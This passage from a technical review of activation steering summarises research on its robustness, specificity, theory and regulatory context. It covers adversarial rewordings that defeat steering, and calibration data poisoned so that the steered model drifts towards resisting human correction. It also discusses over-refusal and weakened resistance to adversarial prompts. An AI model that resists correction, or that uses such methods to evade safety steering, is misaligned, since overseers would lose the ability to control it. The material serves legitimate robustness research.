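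Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, made small edits to wording and spelling that were meant to preserve the meaning, unlike an added instruction, which changes what the prompt asks for. They tested five models on six traits from the Anthropic collection, with 800 calibration questions and 100 test questions per trait. They compared four steering methods: the difference of means, principal component analysis (PCA), a linear probe, and ODESteer, which recomputes the steering direction several times as the activation moves.

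For each test question, software searched for an altered version that still passed an automatic similarity check but made the steered model less likely to give the target answer. The results are therefore close to the worst case, and ordinary typing errors would presumably do less harm.

The drop in probability between the original and altered questions is large but hard to interpret. With the difference of means, Qwen3-14B gave the answer that expressed "religion following" an average probability of 0.88 on the original questions and 0.23 on the altered ones. But the unsteered model already gave it 0.81 on the original questions, and this comparison has no unsteered figure for the altered ones, so the new wording may have changed the unsteered model's answer too. The search also stopped as soon as the probability fell below 0.3, so averages a little under that are unsurprising.

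Le and Le also isolate the effect of steering by subtracting the unsteered model's score on the same question, and report the share of questions on which steering still pushed towards the target. In the worst case, PCA on Qwen3-14B, that share fell from 74% to 10%. This is the drop of "up to 64%" in the paper's abstract, which should read 64 percentage points. With the difference of means on the same model, the share fell from 90% to 41% on conscientiousness and from 81% to 33% on self-improvement, but only from 53% to 48% on religion following.

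Steering fails differently on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In seven of its twelve combinations of method and trait in the main results, steering pushed in the right direction on about 50% of the original, unaltered questions, which is no better than chance.

The abstract's claim that steering lost strength on nearly every steerable input overstates these results. Across the 36 combinations in the main results, the effect shrank on between 45% and 98% of questions, and the share exceeded 90% in only five combinations. On the largest model, it was between 50% and 70%. A change with no systematic effect would weaken steering on about half the questions and strengthen it on the rest, so a share of 50% is not evidence of a loss.

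Le and Le then also altered the calibration questions to see whether a developer would still choose the same layer. They used LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by how clearly and consistently its activations separate examples with the trait from examples without it. According to the abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but in the results the average move reaches 20 for PCA on the largest model. With the difference of means, all the average moves in the main results were below seven.

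The distance between the chosen layer and the one where steering works best matters more to a developer. The researchers found the best layer by trying every one. For the difference of means on Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator came within one or two layers of the best when it used the original questions. With the altered questions, it missed by about 9, 15 and 17 layers on the three traits. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it missed by at most about three layers.

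Computing the vectors from altered questions restored some of the lost effect. The gains were clearest for PCA and the difference of means on the medium and large models, smaller for the probe, and almost absent for ODESteer. Performance on the original questions mostly held up. But LayerNavigator often failed to find the best layer for the new vectors, so a developer who relied on it would miss much of the benefit. The tests used the same kinds of alteration as the new calibration data, so they did not measure how well the vectors work on other kinds.

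### One strength for all conditions

A researcher can often rescue a weak steering vector by adjusting its strength for each new test, but a developer usually can't do this once the system has shipped. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates steering methods under this restriction. It fixes each method's strength at the value that gives the best control on held-out calibration data. To pass at that strength, the method must produce the intended behaviour on ordinary inputs, leave the model's general abilities intact, and keep working when the context changes.

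Some methods failed even before the context changed. On a task where the intended answer avoids hallucination, or invented information, unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat chose that answer 58% of the time. The difference of means raised this to 84% and a probe-based method raised it to 88%, but two methods based on principal components lowered it to 28%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means raised the rate only from 52% to 56%, and the probe-based method did not improve it. On general knowledge and reading tests, the difference of means often left the Llama models' scores almost unchanged, while the methods based on principal components lowered them more consistently.

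The benchmark then changes the context but keeps the target behaviour the same, for example by giving the model a role or rewriting the template around the question. On the hallucination task, a role prompt lowered the difference-of-means control score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.78 to 0.67 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.80 to 0.75 for Gemma-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.52 to 0.53. A new template changed the scores by between −0.06 and +0.02 across four models.

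These losses are modest, and because they compare one steered score with another, part of each loss may come from the model rather than the steering. Llama's loss still matters because steering had raised its score from 0.59 to 0.78, and the role prompt lowered it by more than half as much. Ding and colleagues describe the brittleness across all their methods and stress tests as substantial.

### Three kinds of specificity

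So far the question has been whether the intended effect survives. A steering vector can also keep its intended effect and damage something else. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide specificity, the degree to which an edit changes only what it was meant to change, into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
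- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. If the aim is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the model should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robustness specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour when the inputs change.

The third kind, robustness specificity, concerns the behaviour that the edit was supposed to leave alone. It differs from the robustness that Le and Le measured, which is whether the intended effect survives a change of input. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks and found at least partial tests of control specificity in two, and no tests of robustness specificity in any.

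Two case studies on four models with between 2 and 8 billion weights compared five steering methods, using vectors computed from 256 examples. The calibration data included examples meant to protect the related behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals.

The first case study concerned over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering mostly fixed this. With the difference of means, the share of such requests that Llama-3.2-3B answered rose from 68% to 100%, and from 64% to 95% on a harder set from another source. Steering preserved general abilities, except with one method on one model. It also mostly preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests, which fell by at most 10 percentage points. But it weakened all four models' resistance to adversarial prompts.

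The second case study concerned unfaithful answers. A model that receives a passage along with a question should follow the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learnt in training. In one test, the model is asked who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the edited passage names Duke, so the faithful answer is Duke. The model should still answer Arkansas if it receives no passage, or an irrelevant one about the 1996 championship, which Kentucky won.

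These are the results for the difference of means. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

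All five methods lowered accuracy with irrelevant passages on all four models (third column), which suggests that steering made the models rely more on any passage, relevant or not. Systems that look up documents before answering often retrieve irrelevant passages, so this failure can occur without an attacker. A developer who saw only the first two columns would probably approve the edit.

The protective examples did not prevent it. They covered questions with no passage, where accuracy held up. Developers could also add irrelevant passages to the calibration data, but this only helps with changes they have thought of. Similarly, Goyal and Daumé say that tuning a vector on known adversarial prompts may not protect against new ones.

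### Corrupted calibration data

In all these experiments, the original calibration examples were meant to be correct. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted theirs in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to human correction. Each steering vector came from 800 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair showed the behaviour and the other did not.

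They replaced some of the pairs with random text, swapped the labels within some pairs, or replaced some with pairs for a different behaviour. The likely effect on a difference of means follows from simple algebra. Let v be the vector that clean data would give and p the corrupted fraction. On average, the three kinds of corruption give

- random text: (1 − p)v
- swapped labels: (1 − 2p)v
- pairs for another behaviour, whose own vector is w: (1 − p)v + pw.

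Random text has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out and only shortens the vector. Swapped labels shorten it faster: at 40% corruption, they leave the vector at 20% of its original length, compared with 60% for random text. The measurements fit this pattern, since both kinds of corruption shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Random text did little harm to steering, while swapped labels weakened it considerably once they exceeded 20% of the data. A developer could recover most of the loss by retuning the steering strength, but would need some trustworthy data to do so.

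Pairs for another behaviour do more damage because they also change the vector's direction. In one experiment, the target behaviour was willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and the corrupting pairs were for resistance to correction. The vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of −0.67, so a clean coordination vector would suppress resistance. If the two vectors had equal length, replacing 30% of the coordination pairs with resistance pairs would change the steering vector's component along the resistance direction from −0.67 to about −0.17 of that length, removing most of the suppression. In the experiment, this kind of corruption weakened the willingness to coordinate and pushed the model towards resisting correction.

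Overall, Anderson and colleagues found that the ordinary mean preserves the intended behaviour when up to about 10–20% of the data is corrupted. They warn that because the intended behaviour still looks normal, a developer may not notice that the vector has picked up a second one.

A possible remedy is to replace the mean with a robust mean, an average designed to resist bad data. The version that worked best, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary mean to locate the centre, gives points less weight the further they lie from it, and averages again. When random text corrupted up to 30% of the data, this method steered as well as it would have with clean data. When labels were swapped, it came close to clean performance except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the damage when the intruding behaviour's direction was roughly opposite to the intended one.

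The robust mean was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. When the researchers mixed power-seeking examples into the wealth-seeking data, it treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the steering vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did. Several other robust means gave almost the same result as the ordinary mean of the corrupted data.

This is disappointing because robust means come with theoretical guarantees. However, steering data do not meet the conditions for those guarantees. If the good data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with equal spread in every direction, an adversary can change a fraction ε of the points arbitrarily, and the estimate will still lie within a distance of order ε from the true mean. This requires on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the length of the activation. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 410,000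 examples, ignoring constant factors, and the experiments had 800 pairs. The activations weren't Gaussian either. The shortage of examples is not the whole problem, because the Lee–Valiant mean still removed only part of the damage with about ten times as much data.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Most figures in this section come from questions with two fixed options. Such tests take little compute and are easy to score, but a deployed language model usually writes sentences. Tan and colleagues list the multiple-choice format as a limitation of their study.

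Multiple-choice and free-response tests seem to agree fairly well for the intended behaviour. Anderson and colleagues removed the options from some of their questions, let the models answer freely and had another language model grade the answers. The grades followed the multiple-choice scores but were noisier. Grading everything this way would have cost too much, so they checked only some of the experiments.

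Side effects on a model's writing are easier to miss. In the study of unfaithful answers, Goyal and Daumé steered Qwen-2.5-7B with a method called ReFT-r1. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose by one percentage point, but the perplexity of its written answers to everyday requests rose from 3.78 to 14.76. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and higher values usually indicate less fluent text. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the steering was harmless. The model's score on a test of written arithmetic also fell by only three points. Perplexity is only a rough guide to quality, though, and a fluent answer can still be false or dangerous.

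### What a pass or a failure establishes

A single failure refutes a guarantee that covers the failing input. If a supplier claimed that a vector never reduces the target behaviour on a declared set of questions, one question in that set with a negative slope would refute the claim. It would not refute a claim about a different model, or a claim that the vector works on 95% of questions.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. As with the 300 ruler photographs in section 1, passing on every randomly drawn question only limits the failure rate in the population the questions came from. With 100 questions, that rate is below 3% at 95% confidence. A search that finds no harmful rewordings doesn't support even this kind of claim about the worst case, because the software tries only some of the possible changes and may have missed a harmful one.

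## Why does an interpretable direction not come with a guarantee?

Suppose an engineer finds a direction in a classifier's activations that separates photographs with rulers from photographs without them. For a guarantee, the engineer must also show that the direction represents the ruler itself, that moving an activation along it changes only how the network responds to the ruler, and that the change grows predictably with the steering strength. All of this must hold for every input in the declared set.

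The failures measured in section 3 show that this reasoning often goes wrong, but they do not show where. Theory and purpose-built experiments can test the claims one at a time. (Stating "everything else" precisely enough to prove anything about it is a separate difficulty, which section 6 takes up.)

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason for believing that a direction can represent a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Several studies support the weak form for particular features, but the strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and moving an activation in a straight line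 along one direction would take it off that circle.

A guarantee about one steering vector requires only that its concept is represented linearly, even if others are not, and that the engineer has found the right direction. Finding that direction is hard because the vector that detects a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), and adds the two when both are present. A probe for "cat" has to ignore "happy", so it must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) works. The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25), and together the two probes recover the exact amount of each feature from any activation.

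The cat probe is a poor steering vector. Adding (1, −0.75) raises the reading for "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers the reading for "happy" by about 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and doesn't change "happy". But even (1, 0) causes problems if the engineer uses it for directional ablation. An activation with no "cat" and one unit of "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). Removing its component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers the cat probe's reading from 0 to −0.6.

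Features overlap like this because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) presents the evidence for linear directions as overwhelming, but warns that an estimated direction may be mixed with other features, as "ruler" was with "cancer" in section 1.

The engineer also cannot confirm the direction by checking that steering works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different edits at a layer produce the same behaviour, so behaviour cannot identify one of them as the model's own representation. The ruler classifier of section 1 is a simple case. Its score is h₁ + h₂ − 5, which depends only on the sum of the two entries. Adding −5 times (0.6, 0.8) lowers the score by 7 on every photograph, and so does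 adding (−7, 0) or (0, −7). All three edits would pass the same tests. But they would have different effects if the hospital attached a second head that read only the first entry, say to estimate the size of the lesion.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors made from seven types of calibration prompt. All seven types shifted the model's behavior as intended on average, but their vectors often pointed in different directions.

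### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt (2026) attacks the hypothesis directly in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, starting from two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. Under "composition as addition", a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", a longer vector means more of the same feature, or more confidence that it is present. Increasing α in the formula h + αv to get more of a behaviour relies on intensity as scaling, and applying two steering vectors at once relies on composition as addition.

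Hewitt's first experiment trains a single vector v₁ together with four strengths. Each strength steers a language model towards a different task, such as answering with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. Making v₁ longer changes which behaviour the model shows instead of intensifying the first one, so the length of v₁ does not measure intensity.

The second experiment uses two vectors, each trained to steer the model towards a different task. Adding them steers the model towards a third task unrelated to either. This could not happen if the layers after the edit were linear, because adding the vectors would then only add their separate effects.

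Nothing exotic is needed for a network to behave this way. Let t be the extent of an activation along v. Three ReLU units in a later layer can compute

ReLU(t − 1) − 2·ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3),

which is zero up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is zero again from t = 3 onwards. Whatever this combination triggers will appear at medium strength and vanish at high strength. Several such bumps at different places along the same line would give several behaviours from one vector. This is only an illustration of how it could happen, since Hewitt's experiments concern what the model does and not which units do it.

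One objection is that the vectors are artificial. Hewitt trained them by gradient descent to make the desired answers more likely, with a penalty for distorting the model's output probabilities. Such a search can find unusual directions that a difference of means would never produce. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call averages of high-dimensional activations more natural, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. He invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

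The objection has some force against the broader conclusion that interpretability researchers should stop relying on linearity, but less against the point about guarantees. To conclude that adding more of a concept's direction gives more of the concept, a developer now needs a premise that rules out vectors like Hewitt's, and nobody has stated such a premise precisely and proven it.

### Why frequent success is not enough

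Additive steering often works, and linear probes often read concepts accurately. Hewitt concedes both points and adds that his constructions do not rule out some directions being truly linear. New evidence also suggests that networks are more orderly than many researchers had feared. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small offshoots. *I Can See Everything*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls this an important update but argues that the most enthusiastic reactions went too far.

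None of this establishes what happens in the worst case. A neuron with one main function may have others, and an edit that relies on the main function will also affect the rest. A high success rate doesn't establish the worst case either. If a steered classifier handles 99.9% of photographs correctly and a hospital sends it 20,000 a year, it will get about 20 wrong, and you can't tell from the average whether those 20 are harmless moles or melanomas. Failures can also cluster, so the failure rate for a particular camera or skin tone can be much higher than the rate across all patients.

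Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, tries to explain the variation between inputs described in section 3. Gao proposes a central axis with sensitive and insensitive sectors around it, so the outcome depends on where the individual sample lies. Under the linear view, one would expect a single direction to work everywhere. Some of the variation is predictable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the activation differences in the calibration data point in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations are well separated. A developer could use these measurements to reject bad vectors early, but they only predict how well a vector will work in general and don't limit what it does to the next input.

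### Activations that no prompt produces

A developer who studies a language model by prompting it learns only from activations that prompts produce. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues in section 1 shows that steered activations almost surely do not match those of any real prompt.

The proof treats the squared distance between one prompt's steered activation and another prompt's ordinary activation as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer with suitably smooth components, this function equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero therefore proves that the two activations almost surely differ. Nikolaou and colleagues had earlier used the same technique to show that two different prompts almost surely never share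 an activation, and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Intuitively, a steering shift will land between these points, at an activation that no prompt produces, unless it is chosen to reach one of them.

Mishra and colleagues prove this for random vectors and then for difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two examples in each group. They also consider a vector designed to make the steered activation match another prompt's. It can succeed at one token, but at the next token the two activations almost surely differ again.

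Given the theorem, a developer cannot conclude that a steered model is safe because the unsteered model behaved well on a million prompts, since none of those prompts produced the steered activations. To apply the test results to the steered model, the developer would need a bound on how much the output can change between a tested activation and a steered one, like the constant L in section 1.

But the theorem does not imply that steering is harmful. It rules out only exact matches (section 1), so it also holds for a steering strength of one millionth, which would leave the output practically unchanged. An activation that no prompt can reach may still produce a good answer, and ordinary prompts can produce harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude only that bringing out a behaviour by steering is no evidence that a user could bring it out with a prompt.

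Their experiments suggest that steered activations retain much of the information about the original prompt. On three language models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights, they used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in turn. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. They leave for later work the question of how close a steered activation can come to that of some other prompt. The theorem also does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a small set of values and so makes exact matches possible in principle. They found none when they tested one model with four-bit numbers.

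### How the effect depends on strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give the most detailed theory of what α does. They study a simplified language model that assigns one activation to each context and uses a single linear map to turn that activation into next-token scores. They assume that concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens, that each context contains only one concept, and that the model has learnt its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of mean activations.

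Under these assumptions, one number per token determines the effect of steering. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting ones. Because the map is linear and the training perfect, adding αv multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

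p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens).

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M across all tokens. Steering keeps raising that average because it favours tokens with a high M. Once the average exceeds a token's M, that token's probability starts to fall. This eventually happens to almost every token, and only those with the very highest M keep gaining probability.

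The same steering vector at the same strength can make a word more likely in one context and less likely in another. Suppose a vector for joy has invented M values of 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for everything else. In one context, the unsteered probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, in that order. "Happy" peaks at about 32% at a strength of 2.25, then falls to 6% at a strength of 5, where "ecstatic" reaches 94%. In a second context, the unsteered probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. There "happy" peaks at a strength of about 0.9, and at 2.25 it has fallen to 23%, below its unsteered 30%.

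The two words together do become more likely in both contexts, rising from 10% to 66% and from 40% to 95%. This is consistent with another of the theorems, which shows that the probability of the target concept as a whole rises with steering strength along an S-shaped curve. A specification about the concept in general could therefore hold while one about a particular word fails. The difference hardly matters in a joyful story, but it would matter a good deal in a radiology report if the words were "possible" and "definite".

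According to the theory, steering also raises the model's average prediction error. Near α = 0, the increase is proportional to α², with a coefficient that depends on how much M varies among the likely tokens. The increase has no linear term because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum of its error, where a small step in either direction raises it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these shapes on eleven language models. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell in all of them, and error on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength. The frequency of the target concept in the output, as judged by another language model, mostly followed the S-shaped curve. The exceptions included settings in which punctuation replaced words.

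Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows, an actual transformer's output scores approach a limit that depends on the steering vector v and not on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales activations to a standard size before computing the output, so a very large αv outweighs everything else in them. A steered medical model in that state would give the same answer about every patient. The theorem does not establish how large α must be for a given model to get close to this limit. The researchers recommend finding the point of obvious breakdown by experiment and then calibrating α below it.

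### Why a safe strength does not bound the next one

Developers often test a steering vector at a moderate strength and then turn it up. A second-order expansion shows what they are assuming. For a single input, let ℓ(α) be the loss on the desired answer, so that a lower value means more of the intended behaviour. Then

ℓ(α) = ℓ(0) + sα + ½kα² + remainder,

where s is the slope at zero strength and k is the curvature there. Suppose s = −0.3, k = 0.2 and the remainder is zero. At α = 1 the loss changes by −0.2, so steering helps. At α = 3 the linear and quadratic terms cancel and steering has no effect. At α = 5 the loss is 1.0 higher than without steering. A test at α = 1 would have found a small benefit.

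In this example, someone who measured both s and k could predict the reversal, but in a real network the remainder is not zero. The joy vector shows how much the remainder can matter, even in the simplified model. In the first context, a strength of 0.1 raises the average prediction error by about 0.0006. Scaling that by the square of the strength predicts an increase of 0.31 at a strength of 2.25, but the true increase is 0.73.

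A real bound needs more information, such as a limit on the curvature of the loss. If the curvature stays between −K and K at every strength from 0 to α, the loss differs from the linear estimate ℓ(0) + sα by at most ½Kα². Measuring the curvature at one strength does not limit it at other strengths, and measuring it on some inputs does not limit it on others.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* offers an explanation of why curvature makes steering erratic. It studies the steering Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. In tests of four behaviours at three layers in each of three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one estimated. Along the sharpest directions, a small change in the vector produces a large change in the output scores. The size of that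 change depends on how strongly the later layers respond to changes in the activation, which varies from one input to the next.

Only 1% to 5% of the squared length of a typical difference-of-means vector lay along the 15 sharpest directions, but that can be enough to account for most of the curvature along the vector. This curvature is the average of the curvatures in each direction, weighted by the share of squared length in that direction. If 4% of the squared length lies where the curvature is 1,000 and the rest lies where it is 1, the sharp part contributes 40 and the rest contributes 0.96. Two vectors with a cosine similarity near 1 can therefore behave very differently.

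The experimental support is mixed. A vector made only from the sharp component steered the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. But random vectors did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so figures near the bottom of the first range don't show that sharp directions are special. The measure also seems to count an input as a failure whenever the steered model ranks the unwanted token above the wanted one, even if the unsteered model did too. The results for refusal on Llama-3.1-8B are more convincing, at 100% in all three layers.

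The paper estimates the Hessian from 12 prompts at a strength of 1, and its bounds apply only at that strength. It suggests that the ratios between curvatures stay the same at other strengths, because the formula for the Hessian contains α² as a factor. But the rest of the formula depends on the steered activation h + αv, which also changes with α. The curvature near h + v, measured at a strength of 1, may therefore differ from the curvature near h + 3v, where a strength of 3 would put the activation.

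### Minimising side effects

If steering inevitably disturbs other features, one can at least try to disturb them as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that does this separately for each activation. It first scales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. The user chooses how closely the new activation x should align with the target, here written β. Many activations of length 1 satisfy d·x = β, and COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

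J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ determines how much each disturbance adds to J. If the non-target features are known directions f, each with a weight, then J is the weighted sum of the squared changes f·(x − h). Nobody has a complete list of features, so COAST estimates Σ from the activations the model produces on a sample of reference text. A change of a given size then adds more to J in directions where the model is often or strongly active.

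Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous version of the procedure reaches the true minimum, but the practical version takes a limited number of finite steps. J also tracks real damage fairly well. On Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks.

COAST finds the least damaging activation with the required alignment, but that activation may still be very damaging if h starts far from that alignment. J also averages over features, so it can fall even when one feature changes more. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the target direction is the third axis and the required alignment is 0.6. The first axis is a common feature with weight 1, and the second is a rare one with weight 0.01. Slerp, a simple rotation towards the target, gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), so the common feature changes by 0.12 and the rare one by 0.16. COAST gives about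 (0.597, 0.533, 0.6). Its J is 95% lower than Slerp's, but the rare feature changes by 0.27.

This trade makes sense for a chatbot that must remain fluent. In safety-critical work, the features that matter most may be rare ones, such as those for a melanoma or a pedestrian on a motorway. The method lets users set other weights, but they would have to know which features to protect and where to find them.

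If the features are listed, J can be used to limit the change in each one. A feature of weight w can change by at most √(J/w), because its own term cannot exceed the total. In the example, J is about 0.0007, so the common feature can change by at most about 0.03 and the rare one by at most about 0.27. A system could compute these limits while running and refuse to steer when one is too high. However, the limits would cover only the activation at one layer, not the answer that later layers produce from it.

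Nguyen and colleagues also show that Slerp, an older and simpler method, is the best solution if one minimises the worst change over all possible features at right angles to the target, instead of the average change. In their experiments, COAST and Slerp performed almost equally well, with average accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of each other on all four models. COAST's large advantages were over other methods, including plain vector addition, which it beat by up to 20 points of accuracy at the same level of steering success.

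### What sparse autoencoders reveal about a steering vector

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that feeding a steering vector to a sparse autoencoder gives misleading results. An engineer therefore can't rely on this method to check the vector for unwanted features, even though it seems well suited to the task.

They computed a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder's two strongest features for this vector had values of 95.04 and 36.34. When they gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, at 89.06 and 35.94. The list of features therefore came almost entirely from the autoencoder's own constants.

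In section 1's notation, the encoder computes ReLU(Eh + b). Training sets b to cancel components that every activation contains. Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's removes these components from the steering vector, so b is no longer offset and activates features by itself. Making the vector longer does not restore the missing components.

A second problem is that the autoencoder's ReLU never gives a negative value, while a steering vector computed as the difference between two groups can contain negative amounts of a feature. Of the features that were active on either type of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that lacked the behaviour. The steering vector should suppress those features, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero, so they look irrelevant. A suppressed feature can also show up as a different feature. One had a cosine similarity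 of −0.82 with another feature that was rarely active on either type of prompt, and the autoencoder gave that second feature a positive value, as if it were present in the vector.

These problems complicate a later and larger test by Shukla (2026). In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used an autoencoder to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, covering four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If the vectors encoded their concepts, the matching features should have been among the strongest 20 in each decomposition. They were at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Shukla takes this as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. But to the extent that the test fed vectors directly to the autoencoder, the findings of Mayne and colleagues predict a poor result even for vectors that do encode their concepts. The test therefore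 gives developers little reason to trust a list of the strongest features, but it doesn't show that the concepts are missing from the vectors.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations for each prompt in a pair separately, then subtracting the feature values. The autoencoder would then receive only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences could be negative. However, each comparison would need two decompositions and would include the reconstruction errors of both.

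## What evidence do aviation, road vehicles, medicine and EU law require?

Makers of aircraft, cars and diagnostic devices usually have to convince an authority or assessment body that a product is safe before they can sell it. None of the laws, standards and guidance below appears to name activation steering, and none requires a mathematical proof about a neural network for approval. Aviation rules come closest, because they allow developers to replace some tests with proofs.

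Regulations apply to the finished product, so they cover the steering vector, the layer and the strength α as well as the weights. Exactly how they apply is a matter of interpretation, because regulators wrote them for software or for AI in general, not for edits to activations.

### Aviation: a failure rate for the aircraft, objectives for the software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration certify aircraft designs. For large aeroplanes, both expect the manufacturer to show that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many people, is "extremely improbable". EASA's guidance, AMC 25.1309, puts this at an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition.

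The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs were supposed to do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. The authorities then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them. The target therefore applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as losing all control of pitch, and not to how often a neural network mislabels an image.

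Engineers can work out such probabilities for pumps and valves, which fail at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, but a program that mishandles a certain input will do so every time, so the danger depends on how often that input turns up, which is hard to know in advance. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), therefore sets no failure rate. It assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and lists objectives the developer must meet at that level. Level A, for catastrophic conditions, has 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace requirements down to the code and back, and show by testing that every condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome.

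These objectives are a poor fit for neural networks. The code that multiplies activations by weights contains very few decisions, so a few tests could cover all of it without revealing anything about the weights. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement either. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed the existing standards and outlined what a new standard for machine learning would need.

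A steering vector seems easier to trace to a requirement than a weight is, because it has a stated purpose, such as "ignore the ruler". Tracing also works in the other direction, so the developer has to show that the software does nothing the requirements don't call for, and a vector can change features unrelated to its purpose (section 4). On this reading, specificity would be the hardest property of a steered aircraft component to document.

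### Where aviation accepts proofs

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, usually produced with software tools. Developers may use them in place of reviews or tests to meet some objectives. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, which means that it never concludes that a property holds when it might not. Developers must also justify every assumption and still run some tests on the actual hardware. The supplement is optional, so a manufacturer can get level A software approved without formal proofs.

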